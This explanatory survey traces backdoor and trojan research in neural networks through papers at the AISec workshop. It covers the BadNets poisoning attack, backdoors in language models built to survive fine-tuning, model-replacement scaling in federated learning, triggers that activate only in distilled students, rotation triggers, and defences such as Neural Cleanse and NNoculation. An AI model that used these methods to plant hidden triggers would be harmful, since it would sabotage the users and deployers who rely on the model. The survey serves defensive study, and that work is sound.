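# Backdoor and trojan papers at the AISec workshop, 2018 to 2026

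## What a backdoor is, and the research of 2017 to 2019

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is a one-day research meeting held every year alongside CCS, the computer security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Its papers cover the use of machine learning for security work, such as malware detection, and the security and privacy of machine learning itself. In 2019 it accepted 10 of 40 submissions, according to the organisers' welcome by Afroz, Biggio and colleagues in *Proceedings of the 12th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2019). The programme for the November 2026 meeting in The Hague has 39 papers (AISec, *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, 2026).

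Between 2020 and 2024 the workshop published nine papers on backdoors in neural networks. The basic attacks were first published elsewhere, mostly in 2017 and 2018.

### The terms, and an example with numbers

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or some property of the input, such as a sticker on a road sign or a rare word in a sentence. The target class is the wrong answer the attacker wants the trigger to produce.

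Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs*, a 2020 paper on detecting backdoors in image networks, contrasts backdoor attacks, which leave a model that performs well on typical test examples, with cruder poisoning, which stops the victim from training a usable model.

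In an invented example, a company trains a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photographs. An attacker with access to the collection picks 200 photographs of stop signs, pastes a small yellow square onto each, and changes their labels from "stop" to "speed limit", the target class. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is 2%. The other photographs have correct labels, so the network can fit all the data by learning to classify signs normally but output "speed limit" whenever the yellow square appears.

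The company now tests the model on 1,000 ordinary photographs, and the model gets 960 right, a clean accuracy of 96%. A model trained without the backdoor might have got 963, a difference too small for anyone to investigate. The attacker runs a different test, on 500 new photographs of stop signs with the yellow square added. The model classifies 470 of them as speed limits, an attack success rate of 94%. A fair test leaves out real speed-limit signs, since the model would label those "speed limit" anyway. The attack needs both rates to be high, but the company doesn't know about the square, so it can measure only the first.

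Changing the labels makes this a dirty-label attack. Anyone who looks through the 200 photographs will see stop signs labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, which makes them much harder for a human checker to spot but also makes the attack much harder to carry out.

### BadNets

*BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University, gave backdoored networks their nickname. The paper starts from how people obtained neural networks at the time. Training a large one could take weeks on many processors, so users paid a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a model that somebody else had trained.

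In the first scenario the user sends a trainer the training data and the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and so on. The trainer sends back the weights. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so she tests the model on images she has kept to herself, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold *a*. A malicious trainer therefore has two conditions to meet:

- accuracy of F_bad on the user's private images ≥ *a*
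- F_bad(x) = *l*(x) ≠ F_honest(x), for every input x that carries the trigger

Here F_bad is the model the trainer returns, F_honest is the model an honest trainer would have returned, and *l*(x) is the label the attacker picks. In an untargeted version, the attacker accepts any wrong answer.

The attacker must fit both sign classification and trigger detection into the weights of a single network, because the user has fixed the architecture and would notice an extra one. Otherwise, the attacker could easily run a separate trigger detector beside the sign classifier and add a final layer that lets the detector overrule it. Gu and colleagues found weights that do both jobs by poisoning the training set with triggered images that carried the attacker's labels, then training on the mixture. Under their threat model, the attacker can also change training settings, such as the learning rate, or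 set the weights by hand.

The first experiments used handwritten digits, with a small "x" in the corner of the image as one possible trigger. Later experiments used photographs of U.S. traffic signs, with triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The network recognised these triggers reliably and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Because a Post-it is a physical object in the street, the attacker doesn't need to break into the car's computer at the moment of the attack.

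Stickers can also fool sign classifiers that were trained honestly. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in a non-malicious model. An attacker using adversarial examples has to search for a pattern that happens to work, while an attacker planting a backdoor picks the pattern first and can choose one that looks innocent. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were cured, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. This is a good argument, since making a network less sensitive to tiny changes in its input doesn't obviously stop it from learning that a yellow square means "speed limit".

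Gu and colleagues later published a version of "BadNets" with Kang Liu as an additional author and a new subtitle, *Evaluating Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, so a citation to "BadNets" can mean either version.

### The trojaning attack

The BadNets attacker has to run the training, or at least have access to the training data. By contrast, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), presented at the NDSS security symposium, describes an attacker who starts from a finished model and never sees the data used to train it.

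In BadNets, the attacker chooses a trigger and then trains the network to respond to it. The trojaning attack reverses this order. The attacker first chooses some neurons inside the existing network, then computes an input pattern that strongly excites them, and that pattern becomes the trigger. Because the network already reacts to the pattern, a limited amount of retraining can connect the reaction to the target class. For retraining examples, the attacker reconstructs stand-ins for the missing data from the model itself. The attacker has less freedom over the trigger than in BadNets, because the pattern must be computed and can't be something chosen in advance, such as a Post-it note.

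The BadNets and trojaning attackers need different kinds of access. The malicious trainer in BadNets controls the training data and the whole training process, but cannot change the architecture. An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset has less control, and depends on the victim's own training to implant the backdoor. The trojaning attacker needs a copy of the model's weights and a way to deliver the altered copy to a victim. Delivery looked feasible in 2017, when Gu and colleagues surveyed how people obtained pre-trained models and found that the usual routes would often let an attacker substitute a backdoored one.

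### Whether a backdoor survives further training

People rarely use a downloaded model unchanged. In transfer learning, they adapt a model trained for one task to another, often keeping the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and retraining only the last few. Fine-tuning is the broader term for training an already trained model further, usually on less data. One might expect either to remove a backdoor by accident.

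Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their backdoored U.S. sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, lowering the Swedish classifier's accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present. The retrained model has different output classes, and the attacker in this scenario only wants triggered signs to be misclassified, which is a much looser goal than having every stop sign classified as a speed limit. The backdoor probably survived because some of the inherited layers still responded to the trigger and passed that disturbance on to the new final layers.

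The question also applies to language models, which users download and fine-tune repeatedly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The host task was judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and the trigger made the model reply that it could not answer. They then fine-tuned each model as an innocent user might, first on clean film reviews, which is the most favorable case for the defender, and then on programming and school mathematics problems.

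A plain BadNets-style trigger, a fixed string of rare tokens, did badly. They compared it with a trigger of their own, called P-Trojan, which they had optimised to survive. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Plain trigger, at release | Plain trigger, after clean fine-tuning | P-Trojan, at release | P-Trojan, after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
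| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 87% to 4% is more informative than the zero in the last row, because the plain trigger was only about half effective on the model in that row.

P-Trojan searches for trigger tokens that let fine-tuning on the clean task strengthen the backdoor. Each training step moves the model's weights in a direction, given by the gradient, that lowers the error on the clean task. The backdoor has its own gradient, and if the two point in similar directions, each step of clean fine-tuning also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) and search for tokens that make it large. To reduce the computation, they take the gradients at the output of the model's final layer instead of over all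 the weights. In one comparison, the cosine was 0.20 for the plain trigger and 0.60 for theirs.

They also give a bound on how much worse the backdoor can get:

backdoor loss after fine-tuning ≤ backdoor loss before + (β/2)Δ² − cgΔ × cosine

Δ is the maximum size of the change to the weights, and β, c and g are constants. The last term measures how much aligned gradients help the attacker. The middle term counts against the attacker and grows with the square of Δ, so the bound rules out a weaker backdoor only while Δ is at most 2cg × cosine / β. The paper concludes that the backdoor loss cannot rise when alignment is perfect, but the bound does not guarantee this for heavy fine-tuning, where Δ exceeds that limit. The bound also assumes that the model stays good at the original task.

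That assumption matters. P-Trojan still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time after the programming and mathematics training, but in those runs the user had mixed clean film reviews back into the training data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting old skills. When the researchers left the reviews out for the largest model, accuracy on film reviews fell to 81% and the attack success rate fell to 67%. A user who preserves the old skill therefore also preserves the backdoor.

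Careful alignment may not be the only way for a backdoor to survive. BadEdit, an older method that edits the weights directly and uses no poisoned data, kept essentially all of its effect on the two larger models, though it worked only about half the time to begin with. A backdoor that survives can still be detected. An existing detector caught 99% of the P-Trojan inputs, but it also flagged 10% of clean ones.

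So further training often removes a backdoor if its maker didn't plan for that training, but users can't count on this otherwise. These models are very small by current standards, and the results could differ on large ones.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send the results to a server, which combines them into one model. The data never leaves the participants and the server can't control what is in it, so poisoning was an early concern. Gu and colleagues say the closest work to their own is a study by Shen and co-authors of a similar collaborative setting, where an attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. They add that a validation set would probably expose that attack, because the model performs visibly badly.

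Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which first circulated in 2018, showed how one participant can do better than that. Let G be the current shared model, n the number of participants in the round, and L₁ to Lₙ the models they send back. In the simplest form of averaging, the server computes

G_new = G + (1/n) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₙ − G)]

The server divides each participant's change by n, so an attacker who sends in a backdoored model X unaltered will barely shift the average. But the formula doesn't limit the size of a change. If the attacker instead sends G + n(X − G), where G is the current shared model, the division by n cancels the multiplication, and the new shared model is X plus 1/n of the sum of the other participants' changes. Late in training the honest changes are small, so the result is very close to X.

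Suppose a round has 100 participants, and an attacker wants to move one weight from 0.50 to 0.80. If the other 99 participants send 0.50, sending 0.80 moves the average only to 0.503, so the attacker has to send 30.5. Honest participants' training in later rounds acts on the backdoor much as fine-tuning does, but the attacker may get to take part in those rounds too.

A server that inspects each submission could easily spot a value of 30.5 among values near 0.50 and reject it, or it could shrink every change to some maximum size. But there are good reasons not to let the server inspect submissions, because submitted models reveal information about the data behind them. At AISec 2022, Ramakrishna and Dán showed how to estimate the mix of classes in participants' data from their updates alone. Two of the ten papers at AISec 2019, listed in dblp's *12th AISec@CCS 2019* (2019), were about privacy: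 *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, by Truex and colleagues, and *HybridAlpha*, by Xu and colleagues. According to the abstract of a later workshop paper, *PROV-FL* by Dasu, Sarkar and Mandal, in the proceedings from ACM (2022), stronger privacy requires that the server have access only to the aggregated model and not to the individual ones.

Protocols that do this are called secure aggregation. In a toy version, two participants agree on a secret random number. One adds it to the value it sends and the other subtracts it. Each number the server receives is meaningless on its own, but their sum is correct, and the server needs only the sum. The server also can no longer see that one of the values was 30.5, because the protocol hides an attacker's value just as well as everyone else's.

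The server can still test the combined model, but a backdoored model is designed to pass ordinary tests. *PROV-FL* adds a check that the aggregated model is authentic, but if a participant submits a poisoned model and the protocol adds it up correctly, the total passes this check even though it is poisoned. Researchers were still proposing new defences in 2025, including *MARS: A Malignity-Aware Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning*. Any defence that examines participants' models one at a time needs either a server that can see them or extra cryptography that lets participants prove their updates are harmless without showing them.

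### How much of this reached AISec

Very little of this research appeared at AISec at first. The counts below come from the workshop's contents lists: ACM (2018), ACM (2020), ACM (2023), the 2019 and 2022 lists already mentioned, dblp's *14th AISec@CCS 2021* (2021), and AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) and *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025).

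| Year | Papers | On backdoors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 10 | 0 | |
| 2020 | 11 | 1 | Removal by knowledge distillation |
| 2021 | 17 | 1 | Removal by NNoculation |
| 2022 | 14 | 1 | Rotation as a trigger |
| 2023 | 21 | 2 | Certified classifiers; malware detectors |
| 2024 | 18 | 4 | Speaker identification; extreme learning machines; graph networks; robust training |
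| 2025 | 24 | 0 | |

For 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2025, the count is based on titles alone, so it would miss any paper that includes a backdoor experiment but doesn't mention it in the title. A few cases require judgement. *Neural Exec*, from 2024, has "triggers" in its title, but these are pieces of text for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a language model's input. They don't have to be trained into the model. The closest paper in 2025 is about poisoning the data used to align language models, also to aid prompt injection. *Trojan Hippo Bench*, a runner-up for the paper award at the 2026 meeting, is a benchmark for attacks on the memory of AI agents, despite its name.

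The workshop's paper lists from 2018 to 2025 include nothing on backdoors in federated learning. The eight papers with federated learning in the title deal with privacy, accuracy or how to make a model forget data. Eugene Bagdasarian, the first author of *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (credited there as Bagdasaryan), gave a keynote at the workshop in 2025 on privacy and security for AI agents.

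## Removing backdoors from trained models: the papers of 2020 and 2021

The AISec backdoor papers of 2020 and 2021 both deal with a user who wants to keep using a model that may contain a backdoor. Discarding the model would be safer, but Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that this can be difficult, because an uncommon task may have only one supplier and a user without the original training data can't retrain.

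### Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is one of the two defences that later work most often had to beat. It relies on the fact that a trigger pushes almost any input into the target class. In a backdoored model, a small change is therefore enough to move every input into that class, while moving every input into some other class takes a much larger change. The method has three steps:

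1. Pick a class, and search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all the other classes to it.
2. Repeat the search for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. Compare the candidates by size, and flag any that is far smaller than the rest.

In symbols, let δᵢ be the smallest change that moves every input into class *i*, let *t* be the target class, and let |T| be the size of the real trigger. Then a backdoored model should satisfy

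δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other class *i*

For the invented sign classifier with the yellow square, the search might have to change about 300 pixels to reach most classes but only 20 to reach "speed limit". The defender then knows the target class and has a rough copy of the trigger. One way to repair the model is to paste the copy onto clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain on them.

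The method depends on the trigger being small. It also needs most classes to be free of backdoors, since otherwise there is no outlier to find.

Fine-pruning, which Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published in 2018, tries to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay idle, and retrains what remains on clean data. This assumes that the backdoor uses different neurons from those that handle clean images. If the same neurons handle both clean and triggered images, pruning either misses the backdoor or damages the model. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell rapidly when they pruned one of their traffic-sign models.

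### Removing a backdoor by distillation

Kota Yoshida and Takeshi Fujino developed a defence that does not assume the trigger is small or that the backdoor uses separate neurons. Their short journal paper, *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (2020), describes the simplest version. The user trains a second network, the student, to imitate the suspect model, the teacher, on clean images only. Their conference paper, *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), adds a search for the poisoned training images. Their AISec paper adds a final round of training to recover accuracy, according to its abstract in ACM's *AISec'20 Proceedings* (2020).

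Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. The usual loss, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, write it, is

student loss = CE + δ × KD

CE, the cross-entropy, measures the student's error against the true labels. KD measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, and δ is a weight here that balances the two. A common choice for KD is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a class and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph 0.90 for "stop", 0.08 for "yield" and 0.02 for "speed limit", and the student gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The divergence is about 0.23, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Yoshida and Fujino assume that the clean images have no labels, so they can't use the CE term, and the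 student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

In the sign example, the company would start the AISec defence with a teacher it had trained on its 10,000 photographs, 200 of them poisoned.

1. It collects fresh photographs of signs, without labelling them, and distils the teacher into a student.
2. It runs both networks on the original 10,000 photographs. On a stop sign with a yellow square, the teacher outputs "speed limit" and the student, if the backdoor has gone, outputs "stop". The company removes the photographs on which the two networks disagree in this way.
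3. It fine-tunes the student on the photographs that remain, using their labels.

Yoshida and Fujino tested this on two image datasets. Distillation disabled the backdoor, and fine-tuning then improved accuracy. The final model was about as accurate as the baseline when the clean images amounted to more than 13% of the training data, or more than 1,300 photographs for this company. The company also doesn't need to check first whether its data is poisoned, because the procedure worked on unpoisoned datasets too.

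The last step could teach the student the backdoor, because any poisoned photograph that the comparison misses goes back into the student's training with its wrong label, and a small number of these can be enough.

### Backdoors that pass through distillation

Distillation should remove a backdoor because, as Yoshida and Fujino write in the journal paper, clean data doesn't activate it. The student is trained on the teacher's answers only for images where the backdoor is inactive. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this advantage because it starts from the backdoored weights.

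Chen and colleagues built a teacher that defeats this reasoning. Their attack, SCAR, leaves the backdoor dormant in the teacher, which classifies triggered images correctly. The backdoor becomes active only in a student distilled from it, even when every distillation image is clean. To get this effect, SCAR repeatedly distils a trial student during the teacher's training and adjusts the teacher to reduce a sum of four errors:

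- the teacher's error on clean images
- the teacher's error on triggered images, measured against their correct labels
- the trial student's error on clean images
- the trial student's error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's target class

The last two errors depend on the teacher only indirectly, through the student's training, so SCAR approximates how a change to the teacher's weights would change the trained student. It also computes the trigger in advance, as a faint pattern over the image that already tends to push ordinary networks towards the target class.

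Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 teacher and three smaller student architectures. The attack success rates, for students that imitate the teacher's outputs, were:

| Dataset and trigger | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, computed trigger | 1.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% |
| 50 ImageNet classes, computed trigger | 2.1% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 53.6% |
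| CIFAR-10, plain white patch | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The last row matters most for Yoshida and Fujino. With a plain BadNets-style patch, even this elaborate training failed to transfer the backdoor to the students. When the researchers instead kept the computed trigger and dropped the trial student, the three students still misclassified 83%, 52% and 31% of triggered images. So part of the effect probably comes from the trigger itself. It resembles an adversarial example, and SCAR trains the teacher to resist it while the students remain vulnerable.

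SCAR's attacker also controls all of the teacher's training, while in the AISec paper the attacker only slips images into a dataset and the defender can train the teacher. SCAR therefore doesn't refute the 2020 results, but it shows that distilling with clean images doesn't guarantee a clean student when the teacher comes from a stranger. Scanning the teacher with Neural Cleanse didn't help either, since it found nothing unusual about the real target class in any of three SCAR teachers and wrongly flagged two other classes in one of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should always test the student. A similar attack called BadBone activates when a user customises a downloaded model, and Neural Cleanse passed all six of its poisoned models as clean, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

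Distillation images can also introduce a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reverses the usual threat by pairing a clean teacher with poisoned images. The attacker alters images until the teacher assigns them to the target class, then adds a trigger, which the student learns to associate with that class. The attack worked even when 10% of the images were poisoned, so it is a risk for defenders who gather unlabelled photographs from the internet. Distillation on synthetic images may transfer a backdoor too, according to *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*.

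Results on language models fit the original reasoning fairly well. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors largely failed to pass to students, which it attributes to their triggers rarely occurring in distillation text. In the paper's own attack, the attacker succeeds by anticipating which datasets the user might distil on. This requires direct control of the teacher and some knowledge of those datasets, though knowing their general domain can be enough.

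### NNoculation

The AISec 2021 defence, *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021), assumes a user with much less to work with, who downloaded the model, never saw its training data, and has only a small set of clean, labelled images for checking accuracy. Once the model is in use, an attacker who wants to exploit the backdoor has to give it inputs containing the trigger, so NNoculation collects those inputs and learns from them.

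Three of the paper's eight authors, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, also wrote the expanded version of BadNets. They also invented fine-pruning, so part of the paper reports where their own earlier defence fails.

The first stage takes place before deployment. The user makes noisy copies of the clean images by replacing between 10% and 60% of the pixels with random values, then retrains the model on the clean and noisy images together. The learning rate is high, to move the weights far from the attacker's values. The user tries many combinations of settings and discards any that lower clean accuracy by more than three percentage points. From the rest, the user chooses the highest learning rate, and then the most noise.

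Noise and a high learning rate both help remove the backdoor. On a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, this stage reduced attack success from 100% to 35%. Attack success fell only to 75% without the noise, and to 98% without either the noise or the raised learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images had barely weakened the backdoor.

In the second stage, the user deploys the original and repaired networks side by side. When they disagree, the system outputs the repaired network's answer and quarantines the input. The two networks are similarly accurate on clean inputs and seldom disagree on them, so a large share of the quarantined inputs should contain the trigger.

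Once the quarantine holds 200 images, the user trains a CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images between two collections without matched pairs. The two collections are 500 clean images and the quarantined images, so the network learns to add the trigger to a clean image.

The final stage repairs the networks, as Neural Cleanse also aims to do, but uses a better copy of the trigger. The user runs the clean images through the CycleGAN, gives the resulting images their correct labels, and retrains both networks on them. The user then redeploys both networks and can repeat the process if a new trigger appears.

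Veldanda and colleagues tested the defence on models with very different triggers. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent. The models with three triggers have three success rates, for lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses.

| Task and trigger | Original | After noise retraining | After final retraining | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pattern; each digit becomes the next | 98 / 96 | 95 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 91 / 2 |
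| CIFAR-10, red square and yellow triangle together | 88 / 100 | 84 / 4 | 84 / 2 | 79 / 42 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it note in varying places | 95 / 100 | 93 / 13 | 93 / 0 | 92 / 24 |
| Traffic signs, photo filter over the whole image | 95 / 90 | 93 / 3 | 92 / 3 | 88 / 4 |
| Faces, sunglasses | 98 / 100 | 94 / 35 | 92 / 0 | 91 / 30 |
| Faces, lipstick | 97 / 92 | 94 / 32 | 93 / 0 | 92 / 2 |
| Faces, three triggers, one target | 96 / 92, 92, 100 | 93 / 37, 3, 0 | 92 / 2, 0, 0 | 92 / 0, 2, 68 |
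| Faces, three triggers, three targets | 96 / 92, 91, 100 | 92 / 30, 7, 14 | 91 / 0, 0, 1 | 90 / 2, 14, 0 |
| ImageNet, red square | 72 / 100 | 69 / 43 | 68 / 0 | – |

The final attack success rates were all below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of about 3.5 points on the first eight models. The defence also removed a clean-label backdoor and two backdoors with near-invisible triggers, all on small image tasks.

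Neural Cleanse did badly in the same tests. It identified the right target class for only two of the first eight models, and the patches it reconstructed for the sunglasses trigger looked nothing like sunglasses. STRIP, which checks each input as it arrives, let through more than 90% of triggered images on three models. The paper says that all the other defences fail entirely on most attacks, but this overstates how badly fine-pruning did. Fine-pruning cut the attack success rate to 4% or less for the digits, the photo filter and the lipstick, though with lower accuracy than NNoculation each time.

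The comparison doesn't include Yoshida and Fujino's method. The closest method it tests is Neural Attention Distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as the teacher. It left attack success at 99% on the CIFAR-10 model. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, points out that if fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, it's unclear whether distilling from the fine-tuned copy will.

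The paper reports its main results under the assumption that 20% of inputs after deployment carry a trigger, which is a lot. If the two networks disagree on 3% of clean inputs and 65% of inputs with sunglasses, then 1,000 inputs, 200 of them triggered, put 130 triggered images and 24 clean ones in the quarantine. That is good training data for the CycleGAN. If the attacker uses the trigger only once in 1,000 inputs, the quarantine receives about 46 clean images for every triggered one. In the paper's test with the sunglasses, attack success fell almost to zero once more than 4% of inputs were triggered.

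Veldanda and colleagues answer that an attacker who stays below that level can't do much damage overall. That is reasonable for a service that sorts millions of photographs, but less reassuring for a face recogniser on a locked door, because the attacker only needs to get in once and the sunglasses trigger still works about a third of the time after the first-stage repair.

The paper also reports tests of two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker trains the backdoor with noisy images to prepare it for the defence's first stage. The reported final success rates were again below 4%. In the other, the attacker doesn't use the sunglasses trigger until the defence has dealt with the lipstick and eyebrow triggers. The sunglasses worked 7% of the time after the first round of repair and never worked after another round. These tests are fairly mild, and the paper leaves stronger ones to future work.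 An obvious candidate is an attacker who floods the quarantine with misleading images.

The defense also works less well with less clean data. The face dataset had nine clean images per person, and with only a quarter of them, the sunglasses trigger still worked 34% of the time after the final stage. The paper lists other limits. All the experiments used images, and random pixel noise has no direct equivalent in text. All the attacks poisoned training data rather than editing the weights by hand. Training the CycleGAN took roughly five hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and some users may not have the time or hardware for that.

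### What the defences need, and how well detection works now

The four defences ask for different things, and a user's situation may rule some of them out:

| Defence | Clean images | Labels for them | Suspect training data | Live triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yoshida and Fujino's distillation | Yes, over 13% of the training set for full accuracy | No | Yes, with its labels | No |
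| NNoculation | Yes, 9 to 500 per class in the tests | Yes | No | Yes |

Yoshida and Fujino's method suits a company that trained a model on data it doesn't trust and can cheaply collect more images. Someone who downloaded a finished model can do the distillation but not the later steps, because they have no training set to clean. NNoculation suits the downloader if they can tolerate the first few attacks.

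*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent assessment of the field. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate teams tested them on models that those research teams hadn't seen. TrojAI concentrated on models that had already been trained, which is similar to the situation of someone who downloads a model. It added backdoor removal to its goals in 2022.

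Two kinds of detector emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It's fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but it gets much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The basic idea behind Neural Cleanse has therefore lasted well since 2019, although the original version missed most of the backdoors in the NNoculation tests.

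Detectors for one kind of model often failed on another, and moving from images to text took the teams significant work. Clean models also complicate detection, because they can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these "natural trojans" much like a planted trigger, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

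Removal methods are less advanced than detection methods. According to the report, removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. For large language models, even detection is unsolved. There are too many possible inputs to search, and the trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, with no fixed pattern to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for these models.

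## New triggers and new aims: the papers of 2022 and 2023

Most of the defences described so far suit attacks that resemble BadNets. In these attacks, the attacker adds something to the input, adds the same thing every time, and makes the model give a wrong answer. Three AISec papers from 2022 and 2023 each drop one of these features.

### Rotation as the trigger

*Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses an object's rotation as the trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to the picture. In the main example, a few training photographs show stop signs tilted by 45 degrees and labelled as 20 km/h speed limits. The trained model classifies upright stop signs correctly but classifies tilted ones as speed limits. The attacker contributes images but doesn't control the training or know anything about the network. Earlier work had already used rotation as a trigger for 3D point clouds.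 A 2024 AISec paper uses another natural property, the emotion in a speaker's voice.

A network can learn this because nothing built into it makes it treat a tilted sign as the same sign. Stop signs in ordinary photographs are nearly always upright, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the rule that a tilted one should be labelled "speed limit".

Wu and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. Suppose the tilt of ordinary signs follows a bell curve C around 0°, with standard deviation σ, and the tilt of poisoned signs follows the same curve B around the trigger angle β. If ρ is the poisoning rate, the best possible classifier gives a sign at angle *x* the attacker's label with probability

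ρB(x) / [(1 − ρ)C(x) + ρB(x)]

Setting this to one half gives the angle at which the attacker's label becomes the more likely one:

x = β/2 + (σ²/β) × ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With an assumed σ of 5° and 1% poisoning, this point is at about 25° for a 45° trigger, so a sign tilted by 45° is well past it. For a 15° trigger, the point is at about 15°, so the odds of either outcome are roughly even.

The experiments used 39,211 training photographs of German traffic signs, 10,000 of faces, and about 16,000 from PASCAL VOC, an object detection dataset. An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Rotating a whole photograph normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which could act as a trigger, so the researchers cut the sign and face images from larger originals. For object detection, they pasted tilted bottles into other scenes. The table gives attack success rates in per cent,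 except in the last row.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | 0.01% | 15 | 62 | 69 | 65 |
| Stop signs only | 0.05% | 66 | 87 | 90 | 92 |
| Signs of every class | 1% | 58 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| Faces of every person (VGGFace model) | 1% | 56 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Bottle detected as a person | 1% | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Bottle not detected | 1% | 85 | 92 | 92 | 95 |
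| Bottle missed by a clean detector | 0% | 36 | 49 | 59 | 80 |

The result in the first row required only four poisoned images. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all the sign and face experiments. With faces, a single poisoned image of one person gave a 100% success rate at 45°, but the success rates for individual people are all multiples of 10%, which suggests a test on only ten photographs.

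The bottle-hiding results look less impressive next to the last row, because a clean detector already misses most bottles lying on their side. The backdoor raises the miss rate there by only about 15 points. It raises it far more at a 15° tilt, but the detector then finds only 68% of upright bottles instead of 86%. The hiding attack is practical in one respect, since the attacker adds the tilted bottle to the photograph without a bounding box and never has to edit a label.

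For the physical test, the researchers tilted a real stop sign, measured the angle with a phone taped to it, and took 30 photographs at each angle. Models trained with 0.05% poisoned stop signs misread 94% of the photographs at 45° and 52% at 15°. The background had rotated with the sign in the poisoned training images but stayed level in the photographs, so the models must have learned the tilt of the sign itself. The angle doesn't have to be exact, since a model poisoned at 30° misread more than half of the signs at angles between about 25° and 45°.

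The obvious countermeasure is to augment the training data with random rotations, so that the network learns to ignore tilt. Rotations of up to 45° either way cut the attack's success rate on traffic signs to below 1% for the three smaller trigger angles, but a 90° trigger still worked 74% of the time with signs of every class and 94% with stop signs. Augmentation also rotates the poisoned images, which can change the angle that activates the backdoor. The model poisoned at 30° became vulnerable between 65° and 80° instead, with a success rate of up to about 60%. Rotating through the full circle removed the backdoor at every angle, but Wu and colleagues warn that this usually reduces accuracy, because the meaning of signs such as "turn left" depends on their direction.

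Augmentation was even less effective for the object detector. It rotates the whole scene, so a tilted bottle stays tilted relative to its surroundings, and the detector still labeled the bottle tilted at 15° as a person 94% of the time.

The preprint of July 2022 also reports tests of four existing defences on the sign and face models:

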